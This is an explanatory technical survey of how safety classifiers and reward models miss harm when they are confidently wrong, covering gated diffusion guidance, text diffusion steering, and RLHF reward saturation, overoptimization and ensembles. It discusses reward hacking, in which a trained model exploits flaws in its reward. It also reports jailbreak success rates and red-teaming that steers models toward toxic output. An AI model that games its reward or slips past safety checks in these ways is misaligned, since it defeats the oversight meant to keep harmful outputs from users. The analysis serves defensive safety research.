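ASCG, which Kil and colleagues published in November 2026, steers image generation away from nudity using a classifier with four classes: ordinary objects and animals, clothed people, nudity, and clothed people with the garish color errors that excessive guidance can cause. They trained the classifier on 6,000 images generated with Stable Diffusion, 1,500 for each class.

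At each denoising step, a method called Grad-CAM measures how much each part of the image contributes to the classifier's logit for nudity and keeps only the positive contributions. The sampler averages these over the image, standardizes the result using the training set's mean and standard deviation, and converts it into a harm score between 0 and 1 with the cumulative normal distribution. Guidance switches on only when this score exceeds 0.1. A score of 0.1 corresponds to 1.28 standard deviations below the training mean, so guidance stays off only for images with unusually little evidence of nudity.

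Once the gate is open, the sampler follows the gradient of log p(safe) − λ log p(harmful). With two classes, this gradient is (1 − p + λp) × ∇f, where p is p(safe) and f is its logit. At p = 1 the factor multiplying ∇f is λ, whereas it would be zero with log p(safe) alone. With λ = 0.5, the gradient for an output at a logit of 10 is still about half of ∇f.

The same holds for ASCG's four classes. When the classifier gives an image a probability of 1 for "clothed person", the two-part gradient becomes λ times the difference between the logit gradients for "clothed person" and "nudity". So saturation does not make the gradient vanish, but the gate can still set it to zero.

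The gate and the probability can conflict because Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the nudity logit, which does not contain the factor 1 − p. An explicit image with a p near 1 may still show enough traces of nudity to open the gate, and ASCG then corrects it. If the classifier finds almost no such traces, the gate stays shut. Without the gate, if "safe" in the formula means the clothed-person class, as its label suggests, the sampler would push every picture of a chair toward containing a person.

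Kil and colleagues tested the gate separately from the masks that concentrate guidance on suspicious regions. They generated images from three sets of prompts designed to elicit nudity and used Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose vision-language model, to classify the images. The table gives the share classified as fully explicit.

| Guidance | UnlearnDiff | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
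| None | 43.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% |
| Every step, whole image | 11.3% | 30.4% | 46.5% |
| Gate only | 13.4% | 29.1% | 47.1% |
| Masks only | 12.0% | 21.5% | 44.4% |
| Gate and masks | 9.9% | 8.9% | 40.7% |

The gate alone made little difference. The percentages fit sets of 142, 79 and 1,000 images, which would mean three more explicit images in the first set, one fewer in the second and six more in the third. Combined with the masks, the gate lowered the explicit share in all three sets. This is surprising because a gate can only withhold guidance. The paper attributes the drop to synergy but doesn't explain the mechanism.

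The gate also cannot explain most of the remaining failures on MMA-Diffusion, because 46.5% of the images were still explicit with guidance at every step and no gate. In those cases the guidance was too weak or pointed in the wrong direction. Adding SAFREE, a method that filters unsafe concepts out of the prompt's embedding, reduced the explicit share on this set from 40.7% to 16.8%. SAFREE does not depend on ASCG's image classifier, so it can act on images that the classifier passes.

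ASCG does much worse when judged by NudeNet, which flagged 69.7% of its images on UnlearnDiff, compared with 64.1% without steering. Some of the disagreement arises because NudeNet tends to flag partial nudity, while the paper counts images that Qwen3-VL labels "partial" as successes. But the share of images in Qwen3-VL's two nudity categories combined fell from 76.8% without steering to 57.8% with it, while the share flagged by NudeNet rose.

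### Guidance through the text embedding

*Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, from October 2025, changes the embedding of the prompt rather than the unfinished image. At each step, the sampler estimates the finished image, runs a safety detector on the estimate, and sends the gradient back through the diffusion model to the embedding. For nudity, the detector is NudeNet, which draws boxes around exposed body parts and gives each a confidence. The safety score is minus the sum of these confidences.

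The sampler updates the embedding only when the sum reaches a threshold, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.2 in the main nudity experiments. If NudeNet finds nothing in an explicit image, the sum is zero and the image gets no correction. If a box's confidence is a sigmoid, its gradient almost vanishes near 0, so it would be of little use even without the threshold. The paper's diagram shows a normalized gradient, which would restore the gradient's length, but the sampler applies the threshold first.

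For violence, the detector is CLIP, which scores how well the estimated image matches the words "bleeding, suffering, with a gun, horror". This similarity score does not saturate as a sigmoid does, but it still has to pass a threshold. The table shows the share of finished images that GPT-4o judged safe for a set of violent prompts.

| Generator | No steering | Threshold 0.20 | Threshold 0.18 | Threshold 0.16 |
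|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 11% | 28% | 53% | 70% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 12% | 42% | 54% | 68% |
| SDXL | 4% | 25% | 50% | 77% |

This is the clearest published evidence of how much harm a gate can let through. With FLUX, 72% of the images were still unsafe at a threshold of 0.20, and lowering it to 0.16 cut the number of unsafe images by more than half. Most of the additional images caught had scored just under the original threshold. An unsafe image that CLIP scores as entirely peaceful would stay below any usable threshold. Lowering the threshold also reduced the FLUX images' average similarity to their unsteered versions from 0.85 to 0.60.

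Steering through the embedding tends to keep the picture more plausible than steering the image directly, because the generator still draws the whole picture from a prompt. On ordinary captions, the FID (lower is better) was 22.0 with embedding steering, 26.9 when the same detectors guided the image itself, and 23.2 without steering. But a plausible picture can still contain a harm that the detector misses.

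### Similarity to a harmful concept

*Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning*, by Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar (2025), lets users describe what they want to avoid. CLIP turns the user's phrase, such as "violence and nudity", and the sampler's estimate of the finished image into vectors. The method uses the cosine similarity between these vectors as h, an unnormalized density of harmful images. The sampler then moves the estimate in the direction that lowers log h.

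The gradient of log h is ∇h / h, so for the same ∇h the push grows as the similarity h falls. At h = 0.05 it is 4.6 times as strong as at h = 0.23. Like the gradient of −log p(harmful), it is strongest on the images that look least harmful. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues prevent this by correcting only images with a similarity of at least 0.23. For comparison, the images' average similarity to their own prompts was between 0.31 and 0.34.

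Their second reason for the threshold is that the density may be unreliable where CLIP saw few or no examples in training, and noisy values there could destabilize the sampling. This is a sensible precaution for image quality, but a detector is also most likely to miss harm in unfamiliar images. A low score can mean that an image is harmless or that CLIP does not recognize what it shows, and the rule treats both cases alike.

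The researchers generated about 16,000 images per method from prompts that tend to produce sexual, violent or harassing content. They scored the images with NudeNet and Q16, a broader detector of inappropriate images.

| Concepts to avoid | Flagged by NudeNet | Flagged by Q16 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 15.9% | 30.8% |
| "Violence and nudity" | 8.5% | 26.6% |
| Violence, nudity, NSFW, harmful | 5.3% | 27.9% |
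| Concepts from Stable Diffusion's own filter | 6.6% | 35.9% |

The concepts in the last row cover only sexual content. Steering away from them cut nudity by more than half, but the share of images that Q16 classified as inappropriate went up. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues suggest that some of the steered images may have been disturbing because their quality was lower. Neither the steering signal nor a nudity detector would have revealed the increase.

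### Classifying the prompt

*CGCE* (Nguyen and Patel, 2025) places the classifier before the generator. The classifier uses only the prompt's embedding to estimate the probability q that the prompt contains an unwanted concept. It was trained on 1,000 pairs of prompts written by language models, such as "a photo of a girl" and the same prompt with "nude" added. If q is at most 0.5, the prompt goes to the generator unchanged. Otherwise, the system edits the embedding step by step until q falls below the threshold or it reaches a maximum number of steps.

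Saturation does not weaken these edits. The gradient of q contains the factor q(1 − q), which is only 0.0001 at q = 0.9999, but the method divides the gradient by its length and takes a step proportional to the length of the embedding. A prompt classified as harmful with high confidence therefore still gets a full-sized correction. The method makes no correction when the classifier confidently labels a harmful prompt safe. The system also checks only the prompt, so it cannot catch a harmful image generated from an innocent-sounding prompt.

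Unlike the papers on the other image systems, *CGCE* reports how often its detector misses. On more than 3,000 prompts for nudity, the classifier detected 99.22% with one text encoder and 99.71% with another. It also flagged 7.2% and 11.3% of ordinary captions, respectively. These rates use a threshold of 0.5. A harmful prompt counts as a miss whether q is 0.49 or 0.0001, so the rates do not show how confident the errors were.

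Nguyen and Patel's test of the step size is a further check, although they ran it for another purpose. They measured how often NudeNet still detected nudity in images generated from three kinds of adversarial prompt as the edits became larger.

| Step size | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.2% | 19.7% | 10.7% |
| 0.5 | 11.0% | 13.7% | 5.5% |
| 1.0 | 4.4% | 3.9% | 1.9% |
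| 1.5 | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The system doesn't edit prompts that the classifier misses, so increasing the step size has no effect on them. Almost all the nudity disappeared at a step size of 1.5, so most of what remained at smaller steps must have come from prompts that the classifier recognized but the system edited too little. If NudeNet labeled the images correctly, missed prompts that led to visible nudity made up at most about 1% of each of the three prompt sets.

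The test did not include UnlearnDiffAtk, the attack that worked best against the system. That attack still produced nudity in 27.5% of attempts at a step size of 1.0, and the results do not show how many of those prompts the classifier missed.

### Steering text away from unsafe examples

A text diffusion model starts with a row of masked positions and predicts the words for all of them at once. It reveals some of the words, predicts the rest again, and repeats this until the text is complete. In *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026) steer this process with SAD, a method that relies on a few hundred to a thousand examples of unsafe text rather than a trained safety classifier.

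The idea comes from a simple decomposition. Let u be the probability that the current draft will turn into an unsafe text, and let D, S and U be the average predictions over all texts, safe texts and unsafe texts that could lead to this draft. Then D = (1 − u)S + uU, and solving for S gives

S = D + (u / (1 − u)) × (D − U)

The model already computes D. The correction pushes away from U with a weight equal to the odds that the draft is unsafe. The weight is about 0.01 at u = 0.01, 1 at u = 0.5 and 9 at u = 0.9. Koulischer and colleagues use the same odds to correct negative prompting, and both methods have the same weakness. If the estimate of u is near zero for a harmful draft, the correction is near zero too.

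Computing the odds exactly would require comparing the draft with all the safe training data at every step, so Yusuf and colleagues estimate only how well the draft fits the unsafe examples and multiply the result by a constant. They compare the draft with each unsafe example position by position. In the exact formula, an example that disagrees with a single revealed word gets a weight of zero, and after a few steps every example would have a weight of zero. They therefore give mismatches a small probability and average the log probabilities over the length of the text.

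The next table shows how much weight one example gets under this relaxed rule, assuming a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a share of revealed tokens that follows the noise schedule.

| Share of tokens revealed | Example matches all of them | Example matches none |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| 25% | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.002 |

Early on, a draft that resembles none of the examples still gets some push away from words in the examples, but those words may have nothing to do with the harm. Later, the weight of this push almost disappears. In the toxicity tests, SAD was active only for the first quarter of the sampling steps.

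The weight also responds weakly to a single good match, because it is an average over all the examples. With a quarter of the tokens revealed and 1,000 examples, one perfect match among 999 complete mismatches raises the weight only from 0.0381 to 0.0386. The comparison is by position, so an unsafe example shifted by one word would match almost nowhere. SAD is therefore closer to a general push away from the examples' vocabulary than to a detector of unsafe drafts.

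The results depend on which examples the developer chooses. Yusuf and colleagues prompted two models with toxic openings from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset and had Llama Guard 3 judge the continuations.

| Source of unsafe examples | MDLM, unsafe | LLaDA, unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.4% | 19.8% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 32.6% | 14.8% |
| ToxiGen | 32.8% | 17.6% |
| BeaverTails | 33.4% | 16.0% |

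Examples from the same dataset as the prompts worked best for both models. For LLaDA, they reduced the share of unsafe text by 5.0 percentage points, more than twice the reduction from examples in ToxiGen, a collection of hate speech. The paper lists the coverage of the example set as a limitation and states that SAD is not a safety certificate. The judge, Llama Guard 3, is also a limitation because it missed about a third of the harmful items in Hu's tests.

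Jailbreak tests gave mixed results. On the model LLaDA-1.5, SAD reduced one attack's success rate from 43.6% to 29.0%, but another's only from 64.3% to 62.8%. With ordinary jailbreak prompts, refusals fell from 83% to 6%, yet the judge rarely counted the model's answers as harmful, and the success rate fell from 5.2% to 3.2%. Yusuf and colleagues warn that automatic judges of safety and refusal may be sensitive to the style of an answer.

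In *The Tokens Strike Back* (October 2026), Yusuf, Shin and colleagues added a gate at each position in the text. The gate applies the SAD correction only where the model's internal representation is closer to the average for harmful responses than to the average for safe ones. They report a better balance of safety, text quality and compute use than existing methods.

The new gate can also cause a miss. If a harmful word's representation lies on the safe side, the correction is exactly zero, even if the draft resembles one of the examples. The paper proves that the corrected prediction is exact when the strength at each position equals the odds that the position is unsafe. A closed gate sets the strength to zero, which meets this condition only if the probability that the position is unsafe is also zero.

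In a standard masked diffusion model, a revealed word stays fixed, so if the gate misses it, the gate cannot catch it later. Other text diffusion models can replace any word at any step. In those models, Yusuf and colleagues check every position at each step, so the gate can still catch a word it missed earlier.

### Scoring with a held-out classifier

Particle steering generates several drafts in parallel. It periodically scores them with a reward model, drops some of the low-scoring drafts and copies high-scoring ones. It uses no gradients, so the factor 1 − p does not affect it, but it would keep a harmful draft with a near-perfect safety score as readily as a harmless one. Yusuf and colleagues found that SAD matched the unsafe-text rate of particle steering with eight drafts in about a twenty-ninth of the running time.

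Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A General Framework for Inference-Time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*. They also used it to steer text models toward toxic output as a form of red-teaming, a deliberate search for a model's harmful behavior. They scored the same samples with the steering classifier and with a second classifier that played no part in the steering. If both scores rise, the text has probably become more toxic, but if only the steering classifier's score rises, the sampler has probably found text that exploits that classifier.

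The same comparison could measure confident false negatives when a system steers toward safety. A researcher would record the steering classifier's final probability that each output is safe, select the outputs that score above, say, 0.99, and have another judge check them for harm. The main results for the systems above do not include this count, as the next table shows.

| System | Response when the detector is wrongly sure of safety | Judge of the outputs | What the results count |
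|---|---|---|---|
| ASCG | Gate stays shut | Qwen3-VL, NudeNet | Total harm |
| Text-embedding guidance | Embedding stays the same | NudeNet for nudity, GPT-4o for violence | Total harm |
| Similarity to harmful concepts | No correction below 0.23 | NudeNet, Q16 | Total harm |
| CGCE | Prompt passes unchanged | NudeNet | Total harm, plus prompts missed at a threshold of 0.5 |
| SAD | Weak push, unrelated to the harm | Llama Guard 3, HarmBench's classifier | Total harm |

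For nudity, text-embedding guidance uses NudeNet both to steer generation and to evaluate the results, so an explicit image that NudeNet misses gets no correction and then counts as a success. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* acknowledges that this may bias the evaluation and repeats it with an unrelated image classifier. The two classifiers differed on some results, but the method still outperformed its competitors at similar levels of change to the image.

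For violence, the paper reports a correlation of 0.943 between safety scores from GPT-4o and Q16 across methods and settings. The two models could rank the methods similarly and still classify many individual images differently. Q16 may also miss some of the images that CLIP misses, because it is built on CLIP, the model used for steering in this test.

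## Overconfident and saturated reward models in training from human feedback

When developers use a verifier's score to train a generator, no gradient passes through the verifier. The update depends on how the scores of different outputs compare, so when outputs share the same near-maximum safety score, that score provides no signal for distinguishing them. Training therefore doesn't remove unsafe outputs that the verifier confidently scores as safe, and a second goal such as helpfulness can make them far more common than before training.

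### How a reward model learns from comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict which one they prefer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual design, a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score r. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, converts two scores into a probability:

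P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

Training minimizes −log P, where P is the reward model's predicted probability of the choice people made. The derivative of this loss with respect to the score gap has size 1 − P, as in a safety classifier's training, so training keeps widening the gap after the ranking is right. A gap of 10 corresponds to a predicted 99.995% chance that people would choose the higher-scored answer.

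In their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as the textbook, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that comparisons determine only score differences. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predictions. A score therefore has no meaning on its own and no natural maximum.

Such a model can be overconfident, because the gaps between its scores can be too large, but its raw scores do not saturate. Saturation appears when a developer uses a probability as the reward, squashes the raw score into a fixed range, or asks a language model for a grade on a fixed scale. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, reports that language models asked to grade translations one at a time often give the highest mark. *RewardVerse* (2026) examined six reward models for video and found that most squeezed their scores into a narrow range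 or shifted them away from human ratings. Two gave many scores near the top of the scale.

### What the generator learns from the scores

The generator's training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting model:

average r − β × KL

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the generator's output probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β is the penalty strength. Setting the penalty aside, the standard method, policy gradient, changes the generator's weights in the direction

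average of (r − r̄) × ∇ log π(output)

where π(output) is the probability that the generator gives to an output and r̄ is the average reward for the prompt. Outputs that score above average become more likely and the others less likely.

This formula uses only the value of the reward and doesn't require the classifier's gradient, so a jagged or misleading gradient does no harm. The classifier can also be flat around each output. If one output scores 0.99 and another scores 0.2, the generator can still learn from the difference. But if all the outputs for a prompt have the same score, r − r̄ is zero for each of them, whether that score is 0.9999 or 0.0001.

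In the running example, where the classifier misses 5% of a generator's harmful outputs, training first makes the harmful outputs it catches rarer. Once those are gone, the missed outputs and the harmless ones all score near 1, so learning stops. The missed outputs then make up 0.55% of all outputs, the same share as under guidance.

The match arises because the best possible generator for the penalized objective multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) builds on this formula. If the reward is log p(safe), the multiplier is p(safe)^(1/β), so training with penalty strength β has the same target distribution as guidance with a scale of 1/β. Weakening the penalty, like strengthening the guidance, therefore does little to correct saturated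 misses.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Scores need not be exactly equal to stall training. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for each prompt

length of the gradient ≤ 6 × L × γ × SD^(2/3)

where L is the output's length in tokens, γ measures how strongly the generator's logits respond to its weights, and SD is the standard deviation of the reward among the generator's outputs. The bound holds however low the average reward is. A similar bound applies to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm.

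In one study, three of the seven text-generation datasets contained many prompts with almost no variation in reward and a low average reward. Training barely improved the outputs for these prompts. Raising the learning rate or changing the sampling temperature did not solve the problem. A short phase of supervised training beforehand worked better, and on some datasets 1% of the examples was enough to reach 96% of the reward obtained with all of them.

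A small gradient at the start could in principle grow quickly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, ruled this out. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least

constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The average is over the training prompts, using outputs from the starting generator. A thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time tenfold, and the true time can be much longer.

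A probability used as a reward can lose far more variance than that. If three equally likely outputs have logits of −1, 0 and 1, their reward probabilities have a variance of 0.036. If the logits are 9, 10 and 11 instead, their spread is the same, but the variance of the probabilities is about 0.000000002. If the variance fell this much for every prompt, the minimum time would rise about 260-fold.

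A reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still give them nearly identical scores. To test the effect, the 2025 study trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using a strong reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. The comparison included five learned reward models and a copy of the stand-in with the same ranking but flattened scores. The table shows four of the rewards, with accuracy measured on pairs of the generator's own outputs.

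| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, all training pairs from the generator | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned, no training pairs from the generator | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| The stand-in itself | 0.256 | 100% |
| Flattened copy of the stand-in | 0.111 | 100% |

The flattened copy improved the generator much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. Early in training, one of the learned models even raised the stand-in's score faster than training on the stand-in directly. Across all the rewards, the true improvement after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy. The learned models lost their advantage with longer training, as their true gains leveled off sooner and could reverse.

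*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) objects that not all variance in reward is useful. When a reward model gives different scores to equally good answers, the generator learns from differences that don't reflect quality. For safety, the variance that matters is the gap in scores between harmful and harmless outputs, which can be zero even when the reward model's overall variance is high.

### Dividing by the group's spread

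Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training algorithm, samples a group of outputs for each prompt and computes an advantage for each one:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) derives that if all the rewards for a prompt are equal, the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes no gradient. If the rewards differ, dividing by their standard deviation enlarges small differences. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) says this division makes training more stable because it keeps prompts with widely varying rewards from dominating.

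The division also removes the information about how large a difference was. Suppose seven outputs in a group of eight have a safety score of 0.99995 and the eighth has 0.99997. The eighth gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.6, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. If it is a confident miss, GRPO makes it more likely at full strength because of a difference in the fifth decimal place. If it had scored 0.99993, GRPO would have made it less likely just as strongly. Programs often add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, which weakens the effect for the tiniest differences. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two outputs per group, only the sign of the difference remains.

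*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes such a case in a recommendation system, where the reward for suggesting an item was the share of people who had named it. A suggestion that matched one person out of 40 could receive the same advantage as one that matched all 40. One training run with this reward went badly off course, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. A run with a different model and a control on list length went well, and the paper calls the amplification a worst case. A developer can also leave out the division. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), this division is the only difference between GRPO and methods that only subtract a baseline.

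### How another goal takes over

Developers rarely train for safety alone. Suppose the total reward is log p(safe) plus a helpfulness score, the penalty strength β is 0.5, and the harmful outputs that the classifier misses score 2 points higher on helpfulness than the harmless ones. This gap is plausible when users ask for something dangerous, because a full answer looks more helpful than a refusal.

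The safety term is almost zero for both groups, so the total rewards differ by 2 points. The odds of a miss rise by a factor of

e^(2 / 0.5) = e^4 ≈ 55

Before this change, there were 0.5 misses for every 90 harmless outputs. Now there are 27.3, which raises the harmful share of outputs from 0.55% to about 23%. The untrained generator's share was 10%, so training for safety and helpfulness has more than doubled it. The average safety score has still risen almost to its maximum, because the classifier now misses every harmful output.

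The next table varies the two assumptions.

| Extra helpfulness of the misses | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.55% | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| 1 point | 1.5% | 3.9% | 23% |
| 2 points | 3.9% | 23% | 94% |

These are the shares for the best possible generator under each objective. A real training run may fall well short of them, especially if the starting model produces the misses so rarely that it seldom samples one during training.

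Putting more weight on safety would not help much. At p = 0.9999, log p is −0.0001, so the safety term would need a weight of 20,000 to cancel 2 points of helpfulness. At p = 0.6, a weight of 4 would be enough. Whether the safety score can offset helpfulness therefore depends on how confident the classifier is, which a filter with a threshold of 0.5 ignores.

Wang and colleagues use the same mechanism deliberately. They combine helpfulness and harmlessness rewards that flatten out above a chosen reference level. They note that lowering the reference for one reward makes it saturate sooner and shifts the optimization toward the other, and they use this to tune the balance between the two. A classifier that saturates on its own shifts the optimization in the same way, but without anyone having chosen the level at which it saturates.

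### Overoptimization

The misses in the example were outputs that the generator could already produce. Training can also lead it to new outputs that the reward model overrates, much as strong guidance can lead an image sampler to overrated images. The reward model's score then keeps rising while true quality starts to fall, which researchers call overoptimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements, using OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimized a generator against the smaller models and tracked the "gold" score that the large model gave its answers.

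They expressed the gold score as a function of the distance d = √KL from the starting generator. One curve fitted reinforcement learning and another fitted best-of-n selection:

R_RL = d × (a − b × ln d)

R_best-of-n = d × (a − b × d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two curves, but in both, a sets the early gain and b the later decline. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. In these experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this finding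 might depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also describes methods that train the generator directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites research in which repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slowed overoptimization, though each round helped less than the one before.

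Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. It grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the starting model brings no dependable gain and risks overoptimization. The logarithm makes data a slow remedy. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only about 25%.

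Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of up to 4 billion parameters. The predicted dependence on M explained 97% to 99% of the variation with error-free labels and about 95% with noisy ones. They tested best-of-n selection and a reweighting of samples that imitates ideal reinforcement learning, but left actual training runs to future work.

All these curves track average quality, so a gold score can rise while a small group of harmful outputs becomes more common, as long as the other outputs improve enough. A developer who stops training at the peak of the curve may therefore already have made the misses worse.

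### Ensembles

One defense against overrated outputs is to train several reward models and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), by Coste, Anwar and colleagues, compares three ways to combine them: taking the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance between the models.

Suppose four of five models give a harmful output a score of 10 and the fifth gives it −2. The average is 7.6, so the output still looks good. Taking the lowest score instead gives −2, and subtracting half the variance (23) from the average gives −3.9. The paper warns that averaging does not stop a generator from exploiting a single faulty model, whereas taking the lowest score works as long as at least one model does not overrate the output.

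That condition fails when the members share an error. In the running example, each classifier misses 5% of the harmful outputs. If three classifiers erred independently, all three would miss the same output only 0.0125% of the time, and the harmful share would drop from 0.55% to 0.0014%. But if half of each classifier's misses come from a gap in their shared training labels, the share falls only to 0.28%. For the outputs in that gap, every member's score might be 10, so the variance would be zero and the ensemble would be as confident as its members.

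*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) reports that Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in experiments that ensembles reduce reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward's flaws, but do not eliminate it. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) review such defenses and note that correlated errors can persist. Razin and colleagues (2025) suggest that ensembles may also help because one member's scores may still vary where another's are flat, which makes the combined reward less likely to be flat.

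### Replacing scores with ranks

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, restore the variation differently. They draw 100 answers per prompt from the starting model and replace an output's reward with the share of these answers that have a lower reward, counting each tie as half. They call the result a calibrated reward, but this is unrelated to the calibration of a classifier's confidence.

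Apart from ties, the new rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, however narrow the original range was. Their variance under the starting model is always about 0.083, so a compressed scale would not cause the slow training that Razin and colleagues describe. Balashankar and colleagues plotted a helpfulness reward model's scores against their ranks for ten prompts. For most prompts, the scores were far from evenly spread, and the unevenness varied between prompts. After training on the ranks, the model's answers beat the starting model's at least as often as with earlier methods.

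The ranking stays the same. A miss that outscores 90 of the 100 answers receives 0.9, and one that outscores 10 receives 0.1, even if all the original scores were between 0.9999 and 1. Like GRPO's division, this amplifies any tiny differences left between the classifier's scores. If rounding has made the scores identical, every output receives 0.5 and the model again has nothing to learn from.

To improve safety, Balashankar and colleagues then deliberately flattened the reward for high-scoring outputs. An attacker can try a jailbreak many times and keep the most harmful answer, so they compared generators by the worst of several answers. They replaced the rank u with −e^(−10u), whose slope is about 3,000 times smaller at u = 0.9 than at u = 0.1. With this change, the generator won up to 5% more of these comparisons than the best earlier method. However, nearly all the training is then directed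 at outputs that already score badly, and these seldom include harmful outputs that the reward model confidently scores as safe.

### The dispute over bounded rewards

Some researchers squash rewards on purpose to prevent overoptimization. Wang and colleagues replace the reward r with log sigmoid(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a good-enough answer. Fu and colleagues use sigmoid(r − r_ref), with r_ref as the score of an answer from the starting model. These functions correspond to log p(safe) and p(safe) in guidance and have the same slopes. The table shows how much of a 2-point reward difference between two outputs remains after squashing.

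| Scores relative to r_ref | Raw reward | Wang and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 and −8 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.0003 |
| −2 and 0 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.38 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 8 and 10 | 2 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

A reward model can hardly distinguish an excellent answer from a marginally better one, but training on its raw score can strongly favor whichever scores higher. Wang and colleagues consider two answers that people would prefer to the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the probability of the second answer relative to the first by 10, while their transformed reward, which squashes high scores, multiplies it by 1.01. In their experiments, the transformed reward gave higher win rates at every distance from the starting model. It also reduced two habits that the raw reward had encouraged, formatting answers as lists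 and telling people to consult a professional.

Fu and colleagues compared nine methods, including the raw reward, by using PPO to train a model with 2 billion parameters. For six of these methods, the table shows how often a separate language model preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's, corrected for length.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.1% |
| Clipping to a moving range | 0.0% |
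| Log-sigmoid (Wang and colleagues) | 47.6% |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% |
| Rescaling by the lowest and highest reward so far | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid (Fu and colleagues) | 70.8% |

Training on the raw reward ruined the model. So did clipping, perhaps because its limits follow the running average of the scores and can rise with them. The sigmoid may have worked partly by stabilizing the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict rewards, rather than by limiting exploitation. Very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable, and the sigmoid helped less in GRPO, which has no critic. Fu and colleagues add that squashing the reward does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run and mainly keeps the model from deteriorating afterward.

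*Chasing the Tail* (2025) proves that reward errors among the highest-scoring outputs do the most damage, because the factor e^(r/β) concentrates the trained generator on those outputs. Ranking the worst outputs backward does little harm by comparison. According to the paper, a reward model that ranks the best outputs accurately is enough to guide training. This is an argument against squashing rewards, which shrinks the differences among the highest ones. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) enlarges those differences instead. It trains a critic that suggests improvements to an agent's work, and it weights each gain by about 1/(1 − s), where s is the current score. An improvement from 0.9 to 0.95 then counts about 12 times as much as one from 0.1 to 0.15. If the score were a safety probability, this would amount to rewarding −log p(harmful).

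For confident misses, the choice of safety reward depends on what information the classifier's logits still contain. The next table compares the raw logit with log p(safe) as the safety reward, with and without the 2-point helpfulness advantage. It uses the running example, with harmless outputs at a logit of 10 and β = 0.5.

| Logit of the misses | Raw logit | Squashed | Raw logit plus helpfulness | Squashed plus helpfulness |
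|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.01% | 0.55% | 0.55% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.55% | 0.55% | 23% | 23% |
| 12 | 23% | 0.55% | 94% | 23% |

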